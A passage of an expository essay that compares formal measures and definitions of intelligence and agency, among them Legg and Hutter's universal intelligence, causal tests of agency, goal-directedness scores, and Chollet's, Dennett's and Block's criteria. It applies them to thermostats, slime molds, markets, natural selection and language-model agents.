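These totals depend on the language used to describe the environments, because it determines the length of each description. Legg and Hutter's formula measures length on a reference machine, an idealized computer that runs the programs for the environments. If the machine's language had a one-bit command for the heated house, but needed 10 bits for each of the two simplest environments and 11 for the reversed one, the heated house would have a weight of 1/2 and the others would have weights close to zero. The thermostat would then total 0.500 and the learner 0.492.

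Changing machines changes any Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can imitate another using a translation program of fixed length. Mathematicians can often ignore this difference, since ten extra bits hardly matter to a string with a complexity of a million bits. But in the intelligence formula, ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

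In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect on scores can be drastic. They start with any rule a computer could follow, even "do nothing", and describe an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no more reward once the agent breaks it. They call this outcome hell. A suitable reference machine gives this environment so much weight that the rule's score is as close to the maximum as one likes. If the rule were the thermostat's, the learner would lose all future rewards the first time it turned the switch on in a warm room.

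The choice of machine can also give a very low score to AIXI, the ideal agent that gets the highest possible score when the test uses the machine it was built for. This happens when the machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to the minimum reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by comparing how easily machines can imitate each other, but the quantity he sought does not exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the restriction would do little to keep thermostats from scoring well. The program that imitates Leike and Hutter's rigged machine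 has to describe the favored rule, but a thermostat's rule is very short, so the rigged machine could still be allowed.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different machine could change the rankings, but they expected little effect on highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical test whose environments are random programs in a language with very few commands. They expected the choice of machine to matter more for limited agents than for very powerful ones. Minor changes to their language left the results qualitatively the same. This suggests that ordinary choices don't cause the failures in Leike and Hutter's proofs, but the choice may still matter for a thermostat, which is about as limited as an agent can be.

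Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, found a partial solution. They allow environments to punish as well as reward, and require the reference machine to give each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, in which rewards and punishments are swapped. An agent that ignores rewards acts the same way in both, so if it earns $r$ in one, it earns $-r$ in the other. The two environments have equal weight, so these cancel and the agent's total is exactly 0. In the invented example, the reversed environment would have a complexity of 4 bits instead of 5, and the thermostat's total would fall from 0.03 to 0.

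A thermostat and a rock both score 0 on every machine with this symmetry. Deep Blue also scores 0 if it chooses its moves from the position alone, because chess has a mirror image in which losing is rewarded, and Deep Blue would still try to win there. This brings the formula closer to Wang's view that a fixed skill isn't intelligence, however impressive. The scores of agents that do respond to rewards still depend on the machine.

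But the real world doesn't have this symmetry. Things that smell like food to an animal nourish it much more often than they poison it. Legg and Veness suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that each problem is weighted by how often it comes up. On such a machine, a slime mold could get a positive score from a fixed tendency to move toward food, and a thermostat might get one if cold houses were common.

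Alexander and Hutter suggest that a score's dependence on the machine could be an advantage, because there may be many kinds of intelligence. One could measure chess intelligence with a machine on which chess is easy to program. That is reasonable, but it means a thermostat's score is near zero only for certain purposes. The reply to the lost-contrast charge works for measuring learning from rewards, but it may fail for measuring success in ordinary houses.

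### What the inputs, outputs and rewards would be

The formula can't score a system until someone has identified its inputs, outputs and rewards. For a thermostat, these could be the temperature, the position of the switch and the householder's comfort. The reward isn't obvious even for people. Legg and Hutter call reward "an interpretation of the state of the environment" and admit that the universe doesn't itself define rewards for particular agents. They think a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that interprets events and rewards the agent.

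For a market, the inputs could be bids and asks, and the outputs trades. The agent would then be the auction rules, which match buyers with sellers the same way whatever the results. On a symmetric machine, such rules would score 0. If the agent includes human traders, it could do anything they can, such as play chess, so it might score very well for reasons unrelated to prices. Abel and colleagues point out that nearly all agents have several plausible boundaries, and that important properties, such as which policy is best, can change with the boundary.

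Natural selection looks easier to fit into the formula. Its action could be the mix of types in the next generation, and its reward the number of offspring. The replicator equation would then be a rule that responds to rewards, so a symmetric machine wouldn't automatically give it a score of 0. But the formula compares the same agent's performance across many environments, and nobody can take natural selection out of the living world and test it on an unrelated task such as guessing coin tosses.

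Programmers can apply variation and selection to coin tosses or anything else, but they have to supply the variations and decide what counts as success. Any intelligence score for the procedure would depend heavily on those choices. It would reveal little about the process that produced eyes, which also relied on DNA, developing embryos and a great many organisms struggling to survive. Anyone who calls natural selection or a market only slightly intelligent therefore has to decide first whether they are scoring the general procedure or the particular system that carries it out.

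## Formal tests that separate agents from devices

Anyone who scores a thermostat or a market on how well it achieves its goals assumes that it has goals. Several groups of researchers have designed formal tests of that assumption. Most of these tests start from Dennett's intentional stance but replace the informal judgment about what predicts a system well with a calculation or an experiment.

### Comparing two kinds of prediction

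*Agents and Devices*, by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, compares two ways of predicting what a system will do. A device description gives the system's output for each input. An agent description names a goal and predicts that the system will usually do whatever serves it best. The test averages the predictions of many device descriptions, does the same for many goals, and sees which average did better. If both kinds of description are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives:

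$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

- $M_g$ is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the actions the system actually took.
- $M_d$ is the same average for the device descriptions.

If the observed actions had a probability of 3% under the goals and 1% under the devices, the system would have a 75% chance of being an agent.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a marker that they moved around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device description says how the marker moves for each combination of its last move and what is in front of it. There are 24 combinations and four possible moves, so there are about 280 trillion devices that always respond the same way to the same combination. The agent descriptions have only four goals, one for each balloon. The agents know the map and make mistakes at an unknown rate.

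Both averages improve with experience. The first time a combination comes up, the device average gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the marker keeps making the same move in that situation, the probability rises to 2/5, then 3/6, then 4/7. For a given goal with one best move at each step, the agent average expects that move with a probability of 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4 if the marker keeps choosing well. The published results correspond to these odds:

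| What the marker did | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 were enough | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Running in circles repeats a few combinations, so the device average soon predicts it well. Both kinds of description predict random movement poorly, though the device average does slightly better.

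The verdicts also depend on which goals the test includes. In another trial, the marker headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Agents with a single fixed goal predicted this so poorly that the odds favored the device average by about a trillion to one. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals, the odds favored the agent average by about 700 trillion to one. The marker that turned at walls might also have done better as an agent if "avoid walls" had been one of the goals.

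Outside the grid, one can weight each description by its length, as Legg and Hutter's formula weights environments. A thermostat then falls near the dividing line, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo's policy network, the part of Google DeepMind's go program that proposes moves, is a clearer case. It plays well by reacting to the board, without looking ahead. A device description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "win at go" is very short, so the network looks like an agent.

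However, a program of fixed length can take any goal and work out the best action. Adding that program to an agent description turns it into a device description, so the agent description can be shorter by at most a fixed number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time, since planning is slow. They propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal as well, because agents would not be penalized for planning time and almost everything might otherwise look like an agent. These changes are reasonable, but they could determine whether a borderline case such as a thermostat counts as an agent or a device.

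### Changing what an action does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that the prediction test depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, so the test might wrongly classify it as an agent. They also point out that the test reveals little when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no description can be much shorter than the choice itself.

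The rock is not the most convincing example, since "stays where it is" predicts its behavior as well as "blocks the pipe" and is just as short. A long series of accidental successes would also be very unlikely, and the prediction test relies on that. But the objection is right that the test leaves out what the system would have done if the world had worked differently.

Kenton and colleagues therefore define agents as systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. Simplified, their procedure is:

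1. Choose variables for the system's action, its effects and the outcome it may be pursuing.
2. Change how the action produces the outcome, in a way the system can find out about.
3. See whether the system's policy changes.
4. Cut the action off from its effects and try again. If the policy still changes, it wasn't changing for the sake of those effects.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1$, or 70%. Changing the ice or the cheese changes the best choice:

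| Chance of ending up on the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if the mouse chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

The mouse has to be able to learn about each change, for example over many trials. If it then switches sides in line with the table, it is an agent. Further changes can show what it wants. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, which would show that its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure identifies decisions and goals correctly if, among other conditions, agents always respond to a change with the best available policy.

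For the thermostat, they imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. With the limits used earlier, a thermostat in a room at 17 °C would switch the machine on and leave it on as the room got colder, because the temperature would never reach 21 °C. The thermostat fails the test, although it copes well with an open window, which changes the temperature but not what the switch does.

If a thermostat's designers had known that the machine it controls would cool the room, they would probably have built the thermostat to switch the machine on when the room was too warm. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. This makes precise the old reply that a thermostat's goal belongs to the people who made or set it.

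They reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Once training ends, the frozen policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so it isn't an agent. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. Language models that adapt within a conversation are harder to classify.

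### Slime molds, markets and natural selection

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss slime molds, markets or natural selection, so applying their test to these cases means extending it. For a slime mold, experimenters would have to change what its movements achieve, for example by putting food wherever it smelled of lavender and none where it smelled of oats. If the slime mold came to seek out lavender, it would pass, but it would also have shown associative learning, for which there is little good evidence in slime molds.

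Habituation in slime molds probably doesn't pass the test. Slime molds that cross bitter bridges to food become less reluctant to cross, but this may not be a response to the results of crossing. Boussard and colleagues found that cells which had only absorbed salt, without crossing anything, later behaved somewhat like trained ones. The fourth step screens out this kind of change.

Whether the slime mold passes in the bandit experiment depends on what counts as its decision. If the decision is which strip of agar to follow, the slime mold would pass, because most cells would follow the strip on the other side if the experimenters put the richer food there. If the decision is where to move next, given the food found so far, it would fail, because the best-fitting rule is the same whichever side is richer.

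To apply the test to a market, suppose an exchange began to serve the lowest bids first. Human buyers would learn to bid less and so pass the test, while Gode and Sunder's random traders would bid as before and fail. The auction's rules would not adapt in either case, so the test gives no reason to treat the market as an agent in addition to its traders.

Natural selection does surprisingly well on this kind of test. If wet years became rare, desert plants that prepared most of their seeds for wet years would leave fewer offspring, and their share of the population would fall. If preparing for rain made no difference to survival, selection would not change their share. The mix of plant types therefore seems to adapt for the sake of reproduction.

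But a rock containing two radioactive isotopes passes the test in the same way. If one could swap their decay rates, the other isotope would come to dominate, and if both decayed at the same rate, their shares would not change. Kenton and colleagues rule out such cases in their proof by assuming that only decisions adapt like this, and they acknowledge that without their stronger assumptions the procedure may find agents that aren't there. So the test can't show that selection is an agent unless there is another reason to consider the mix of types a decision.

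### Optimizing systems and degrees of goal-directedness

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system without first identifying an agent. Such a system tends to move toward a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting points, and still does so after a disturbance. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess qualifies, because it will still reach the right answer if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. A ball in a valley and a growing tree also qualify. A satellite doesn't, because it doesn't tend to return to its old orbit after a push.

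A heated room with a thermostat would easily meet this definition. So would Smith's auction, where prices moved toward a new equilibrium after he handed out new cards. Flint compares optimizing systems by how many kinds of disturbance they withstand, whether one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on, and whether a tiny change would give the system a new target. A few changes to a robot's memory can make it move a vase somewhere else, but making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require altering the genes in all its cells. By the last standard, a thermostat with a dial is more like the robot than the tree. Flint considers the tree an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent.

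Kenton and colleagues call the proposal insightful but note that it leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Looking for the part that sets the target may not help, since changing almost anything in a system will change where it ends up.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* returns to prediction and gives a score instead of a yes or no. Two of its authors, Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, had also worked on the causal test. For a single decision, the score is:

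$$\max_{\beta}\; \mathrm{E}\!\left[\ln \pi_\beta(a) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

- $a$ is the action the system takes, and $n$ is the number of actions available.
- $\pi_\beta(a)$ is the probability of that action according to a model of an agent pursuing the goal. The model is as random as it can be for its level of success.
- $\beta$ sets that level. At 0 the model acts at random, and at higher values it chooses better actions more often. The measure uses whichever value predicts the system best.
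- $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over the system's actual behavior.

In a version of the mouse example without ice, the mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse does the same, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's moves is −0.50. Giving each direction a 50% chance would yield −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that always ran from it would score the same, because knowing the goal makes its behavior just as predictable. The paper suggests adding a minus sign for readers who object to this result.

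The same arithmetic applies to a thermostat in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. If the thermostat always sets the switch correctly, it scores 0.69. After someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it always sets the switch incorrectly and still scores 0.69, or −0.69 with the minus sign. The thermostat therefore gets the largest possible score on this measure but fails the causal test.

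The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a simulated grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, a program that followed the best policy scored 37.8 when the target was one square and between 16.8 and 21.4 when the target was two to four squares. Reaching a target is weaker evidence of a goal when many kinds of behavior would also reach it.

The measure is limited to situations in which someone has observed the system. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests that combining the score with changes to the environment, as in the causal test, might separate real goals from accidental ones.

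### How much depends on the observer's choices

Abel and colleagues argue that every test of agency depends on a frame of reference, a set of choices made beforehand. They use a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its behavior to pursue that goal. Applying each condition requires a choice. For example, a person's stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A bird seems to be the source of its flapping, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall, but a causal model gives this answer only if someone chooses the right variables to include.

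Kenton and colleagues accept that this applies to their own test. If the model included the mouse's position but not the cheese, the procedure would identify that position as the mouse's goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* adds that one can draw essentially the same model of the mouse with or without separate variables for the rules that govern its surroundings, but the procedure finds an agent only when those variables are included.

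Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if agency depends on the observer's frame, it is no longer an objective feature of a system. They look instead at how a system handles information, and distinguish three classes:

- Class I systems react directly to their input and have no memory.
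- Class II systems have memory, but transform their input by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself in response to their own earlier outputs.

They hold that only a Class III system could be an agent, and that belonging to Class III isn't enough. In symbols, a Class III system obeys:

$$R_t = T_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)$$

- $I_t$ and $R_t$ are the input and output at time $t$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise.
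- $T_t$ is the rule that turns input into output.
- $G$ determines how the output changes that rule.

Kagan and colleagues put thermostats in Class I but list "Bang Bang" thermostats, which switch fully on and off, in Class II. Their simulated thermostat switches at regular intervals regardless of its input, so it is more like a heater on a timer. A household thermostat that remembers its last command seems to belong in Class II, though it isn't an agent in either class.

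A system's place in the hierarchy also depends on how one describes it. $G$ never changes, so one can count $T_t$ as part of the system's memory and describe the whole system as following a fixed rule. In the model of slime mold habituation by Nishi and colleagues, quinine leaves extra pressure in the cell, which weakens its response the next day. One could describe that pressure as a stored quantity, which would put the cell in Class II, or as a change in how the cell responds, which would suggest Class III.

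The results are useful even though they depend on the choice of frame. A train's speed also depends on the frame, but everyone can agree on its speed relative to the track. Similarly, people can agree that a thermostat fails the heater test alone and passes it together with its designers. They may disagree about which of these to call "the thermostat", but that choice depends on what they want to know. Someone who wants to predict what happens after the swap needs the result for the device alone.

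### Why agency is not intelligence

Abel and colleagues say that the relationship between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood, and leave open whether either requires the other. The tests give some reason to treat them as separate, because a system can pass with very little ability. An engineer could add a part to the thermostat that reverses its switch if an hour of heating leaves a cold room even colder. The thermostat would then adapt to the cooler and pass the causal test, as a person would, but it would be only slightly cleverer than before.

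The scores and odds don't measure ability either. A perfect thermostat scores more than three times as high as the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, because the score measures how well a goal explains one kind of choice. In the grid experiment, the marker that wandered for 66 steps got higher odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon, because the longer route provided more evidence.

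Ability without agency also seems possible. Flint cites the AI researcher Eric Drexler's view that a system that identifies faces in images is intelligent but isn't an agent. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) likewise treats agency as a matter of how a system organizes its behavior over time. However capable a system is, Ferreira doesn't count it as an agent if it lacks even one of five elements. One of these is the ability to weigh what matters in the current situation. Ferreira argues that feedback control doesn't provide this ability, because it explains how a system pursues a target but not how one target rather than another becomes active.

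The tests also leave out what the main definitions of intelligence emphasize. Each test can classify a system using a single task, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure gives higher scores to systems that do well in many environments. The prediction test can classify a system as an agent even if it never learns, but such a system isn't intelligent by Wang's definition.

A definition of intelligence could still make agency one requirement. If the causal test were used to judge agency, the definition would exclude the ordinary thermostat. It would probably also exclude AlphaGo's policy network, because if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would keep choosing moves that gain territory.

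## Conditions that would exclude the unwanted cases, and what they do to AI

Proposed conditions other than agency could also exclude some AI systems along with the thermostat. To judge those conditions, we need to know what today's AI systems are like.

### Models, agents and teams

*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) explains how a language model works, using GPT-3 as its example. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these numbers through 96 blocks of calculation, whose settings, called weights, were fixed during training. It then gives a probability for each of 50,257 possible next tokens. The program picks one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again, carrying over only the text.

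An AI agent is a language model connected to other software. Developers give it notes that remain after a conversation ends, tools such as a web browser, and instructions to plan its work and check its output. Several agents can work together and evaluate one another's results.

Ferreira (2026) reports that AI agents can read instructions, use tools, revise their plans, check their progress and keep going until a task seems complete. Most still start only when something outside them, such as a request or a schedule, triggers them.

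### Learning with fixed weights

Several of the conditions require learning, so it matters whether a model can learn when its weights never change. Suppose a language model operates a heater and is shown the room temperature after every action. If an engineer swaps the heater for a cooler, the model's input will soon include several cases in which switching the machine on made the room colder. A capable model would probably notice and reverse when it switches the machine on and off, which an ordinary thermostat never does. The model's weights stay the same, but its actions also depend on its input, which now includes the results of its earlier actions.

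This learning is temporary, because the model starts its next conversation with no record of the cooler. *From Text to Life* (2024) contrasts such simple adaptation with more structural kinds. An agent that writes "this machine cools the room" in its notes can keep what it learned. Pei Wang's definition requires adaptation within the lifetime of a single system, so whether an AI qualifies depends on what counts as the system. The weights alone don't adapt, but the model together with its conversation does, and so does the agent with its notes.

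### Broad and adaptive behavior

Coelho Mollo counts a system as intelligent only if its behavior is general, flexible, goal-directed and adaptive often enough. A thermostat fails because it does one job in one way and hardly uses its past. The definition also excludes specialized systems. A program that recognizes objects in many scenes still performs only one kind of task. Coelho Mollo considers Deep Blue and AlphaGo rational within their games but not intelligent.

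"Often enough" rules out lucky successes, but it is vague. Coelho Mollo accepts this because he is listing symptoms by which scientists can recognize intelligence, not necessary and sufficient conditions for it. The vagueness matters most for the slime mold. It adjusts to its surroundings and is affected by its past, but nearly all its known abilities help it feed. Whether that is general enough depends on the threshold, which Coelho Mollo would set where calling a system intelligent begins to help researchers. If biologists could predict everything the cell does from the way its tubes respond to flow and chemicals, calling it intelligent would add little.

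A liberal scale would avoid this choice, but it would not exclude the slime mold.

Language models easily meet the requirements of generality and flexibility. Their goals are less clear, but Coelho Mollo requires only that behavior suit the goals a system plausibly has, and he doesn't say where those goals must come from. An agent that keeps changing a program until the program passes its tests plausibly has the goal of making it pass, at least during the task.

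### Efficient learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. According to Djordjevic's summary, the measure accounts for what the system started with and how much experience it has had. If two otherwise similar programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other a hundred million, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

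This excludes thermostats and the rules of an auction, which acquire no skills. It also counts heavily against natural selection, which loses most helpful mutations by chance. A slime mold that habituates to quinine learns only to stop avoiding it.

The condition seems unfair to an expert who has stopped learning. Djordjevic raises this problem for his own measure of learning efficiency, on which a trained system that is no longer learning scores zero. He doesn't conclude that such a system has no intelligence. One could instead measure how fast a system would learn if given a new task. Language models do well on that test, since they can often pick up a task from an instruction or a few examples.

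But a language model needed an enormous amount of text to reach that point. If the text counts as experience, the model learned to use language much less efficiently than a child does. If it counts as part of what the model started with, like the brain a child inherits, the model learns some new tasks very efficiently. Chollet's condition can't rank people against language models until someone decides how to count the text.

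### Trying out actions internally

In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, Dennett (1994) sorts creatures by how they find good actions. Merely Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, which natural selection tests. Skinnerian creatures try out actions and repeat those that bring rewards. Popperian creatures test possible actions against information they hold about the world and discard the worst ones before acting. Dennett thinks Skinnerian creatures survive because they are lucky and Popperian creatures because they are smart. This suggests that internal testing could be a condition for intelligence.

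One of Dennett's examples shows what can happen when an animal acts without first working out what its action will achieve. Beavers dislike the sound of running water, and when a researcher played recordings of it through loudspeakers, the beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud.

Requiring internal testing excludes natural selection, because selection can test a design only by producing organisms that have it. The requirement also excludes thermostats, and nobody has shown that slime molds or plants can do internal testing.

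It is hard to decide how much internal testing to require. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, objects that Dennett sometimes counts any creature that uses information from its surroundings to filter the actions it tries. Classical conditioning, the kind of learning Pavlov's dogs showed, would then be enough, so a nematode worm with 302 neurons would qualify. Godfrey-Smith would require the creature to assess an action's consequences internally. People can do this, and some other mammals and birds may be able to.

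The stricter version probably excludes too much. Godfrey-Smith describes bees that learned to choose the larger of two objects and then chose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looked more like the object they had learned to choose. New Caledonian crows failed a test of causal reasoning that two-year-old children passed. It would be odd to call bees and crows completely unintelligent just because they may not be able to test actions internally.

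Some machines pass even the strict version. Deep Blue worked out the consequences of possible moves before making one, so it tested actions internally, though only in chess. An AI agent can write several plans, judge them and drop the bad ones before it uses a tool. People also plan on paper, so the agent could still pass even if it does this in text rather than in an inner model of the world. Dennett requires only that the inner test usually favor actions that would work in the real world. Researchers could check this by carrying out some of an agent's rejected plans and seeing whether they fail.

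### Goals of the system's own

The philosophers Ezequiel Di Paolo and Xabier Barandiaran belong to a tradition that traces a living thing's goals to the way it maintains itself. A bacterium takes in sugar and uses it to rebuild the membrane and chemistry that let it take in more. Because the bacterium is made this way, sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it whatever an observer thinks, whereas a thermostat is no worse off in a cold room.

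Requiring only simple self-maintenance would also admit whirlpools, which keep their shape as long as water flows through them. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, point out that living things also produce their own parts. Adding that requirement excludes whirlpools but still admits bacteria, slime molds and plants.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that single cells can be set apart because they regulate themselves but lack a fuller kind of autonomy. According to the paper, their reactions to light, for example, seem to depend entirely on their species and not on their individual experience. Evidence of habituation in *Stentor* and slime molds counts against this as a general claim about single cells.

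Barandiaran and Rama base behavioral goals on habits instead of metabolism. A person's habits support one another, much as a bacterium's parts do, and together make up an identity. Within these habits, behavior is goal-directed only if it starts with a goal, adjusts to obstacles and ends in a way that depends on whether it succeeds. A guest who wants ginger ale in a favorite glass may try the refrigerator, the pantry, a store and a café, and then start looking for the glass. A broken washing machine that keeps repeating its program isn't pursuing a goal in this sense. Because this account requires nerves and muscles, it excludes slime molds and plants as well as bacteria.

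Both versions also exclude current AI. *Transforming Agency* argues that a language model doesn't maintain itself, that people chose the measure of error used to train it, and that it only responds to prompts. It concedes that a model working as an agent originates more of its own actions, because it can rewrite the text that guides it. *From Text to Life* discusses agents that set their own goals out of curiosity, but these still wouldn't meet the condition, because they have nothing at stake if they fail.

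This may be a good condition for agency, which *Transforming Agency* uses it for, but it is a poor one for intelligence. Suppose a thermostat runs on a battery that charges only when the room is warm. It now has something at stake, but it is no better at solving problems. Conversely, an accountant who finds a clever way to lower a client's taxes is using intelligence to pursue someone else's goal. A defender could reply that the accountant took the job for personal reasons, but those reasons only explain why the accountant did the work, not how well the accountant did it.

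### A single individual that senses and acts

A related condition is that a single system must both take in information and act on it. Firn's objection to plant intelligence, that a plant's parts respond separately, relies on a similar condition. So does Barandiaran's definition of an agent, which begins with an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings. The condition excludes natural selection and most markets, because no single system in them both senses and acts. It still admits thermostats, so it can't be enough by itself.

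This condition may also exclude ant colonies. But Coelho Mollo leaves open whether a group's organization could produce intelligence, and brains are also made of many separate cells. One could count a colony as an individual to the extent that its members work toward the same end, a test Okasha applies to the parts of an organism.

The individual in a language model is hard to identify. *Transforming Agency* considers the text, the operations that transform it and the hardware as candidates, and finds none of them satisfactory. An agent with its own notes, tools and continuing task is easier to pick out. Its lack of a body doesn't seem to matter much. A person can learn from a newspaper that it will rain, and an AI system that read the same forecast could signal a car to close its windows.

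A team of agents could count as an individual if it worked like the company board List and Pettit describe, but not if someone just averaged its members' answers.

### Useful internal structure

To separate useful structure from the mere order of a crystal or a flame, Djordjevic proposes to measure it in bits:

$$C_u = I(M; Z \mid H)$$

- $M$ is the system's internal state, including anything it has learned.
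- $Z$ is whatever will matter for its survival or its goal.
- $H$ is the record of what it has sensed and done up to now.
- $I(M; Z \mid H)$ is the amount of information that $M$ gives about $Z$ beyond what $H$ already gives.

Djordjevic illustrates this with three simple programs. Each receives two signals, only one of which shows the right action. The first program learns which signal matters. The second memorizes the right answer for all four combinations. The third stores only the irrelevant signal. Djordjevic then tests them in 1,000 environments with different numbers of irrelevant signals:

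| Program | Information stored | Useful information | Correct in training | Average success across environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the rule | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% | 100% |
| Memorizes the table | 2 bits | 1 bit | 100% | 54% |
| Stores the irrelevant signal | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 0% |

The first two programs do equally well in training and have the same amount of useful information, so $C_u$ doesn't separate them, but the wider test does. Djordjevic therefore measures a system's range as well as its useful structure. He needs both to deal with a thermostat, because its metal strip carries information that matters for its job. A controller that only reacts may do well in a narrow niche but will have a small range.

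Useful structure can be evolved or spread over a group, so slime molds, plants and ant colonies can all have it. AI systems can have it too, because people may choose the goal and a trained model keeps its structure after it stops learning. The condition therefore doesn't exclude AI, but it excludes few of the organisms either. It also requires someone to decide what matters to the system. Prices contain information useful to traders, but it is unclear whether anything matters to the market itself.

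### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He imagines a machine whose programmers have listed every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always responds sensibly. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After the person answers, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. The machine can respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of any clever reply it gives.

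Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Even if the moves are brilliant, they aren't evidence of how well the copier can play chess.

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block estimates that there might be $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words. A conversation of 100 such sentences could then go in $10^{1500}$ ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that a definition of the concept of intelligence has to be right about possible machines as well as actual ones. This reply works against people who offer such a definition, but not against Coelho Mollo, who wants only a description that is useful for real and realistic systems.

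Another objection is that Block is prejudiced in favor of minds like ours. He answers that Martians could be intelligent even if they processed information very differently from people. His argument rules out one kind of process but does not require any other specific kind.

This condition is hard to apply. Block suspects that intelligence needs a richer process, perhaps one that uses general principles of learning and problem-solving, but admits that he can't say much more. The thermostat clearly fails, since its rule is a lookup table with a few entries. The slime mold is a less clear case, because its tubes neither look up answers nor apply general principles in any obvious way.

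Block's table would also appear to learn within a conversation. If someone told it to use "blue" to mean "red", it would, because the programmers would have included such conversations. So a language model's replies alone can't show that it learns. But GPT-3 has only 175 billion weights. Block's $10^{15}$ sentences outnumber them by more than 5,000 to one, and those sentences can be combined into far more conversations. The model can't have stored a separate reply to each conversation, so it must compute most of its replies from something more compact.

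A language model may still repeat memorized passages, and Block's objection applies to those. It doesn't apply when a model solves a problem nobody had solved before, because no one else had thought of the answer.

### The conditions compared

The results below assume the stricter version of the internal testing condition and the metabolism-based version of the own goals condition. They also assume that an AI system's training counts as part of what it started with. "Market" means the trading rules and prices, excluding the traders' abilities.

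| Case | Broad, adaptive behavior | Efficient learning | Internal testing | Own goals | Single individual | Useful structure | Right inner process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No | Yes | A little | No |
| Slime mold | Borderline | Little evidence | No evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Plant | Borderline | Disputed | No evidence | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Unclear |
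| Ant colony | Borderline | Little evidence | No evidence | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Unclear |
| Market | No | No | No | No | No | Arguable | Unclear |
| Natural selection | No | No | No | No | No | Arguable | Unclear |
| Language model with fixed weights | Mostly | Within a conversation | In written plans | No | Doubtful | Yes | Probably |
| Agent with memory and tools | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Arguable | Yes | Probably |
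| Large team of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on its organization | Yes | Probably |

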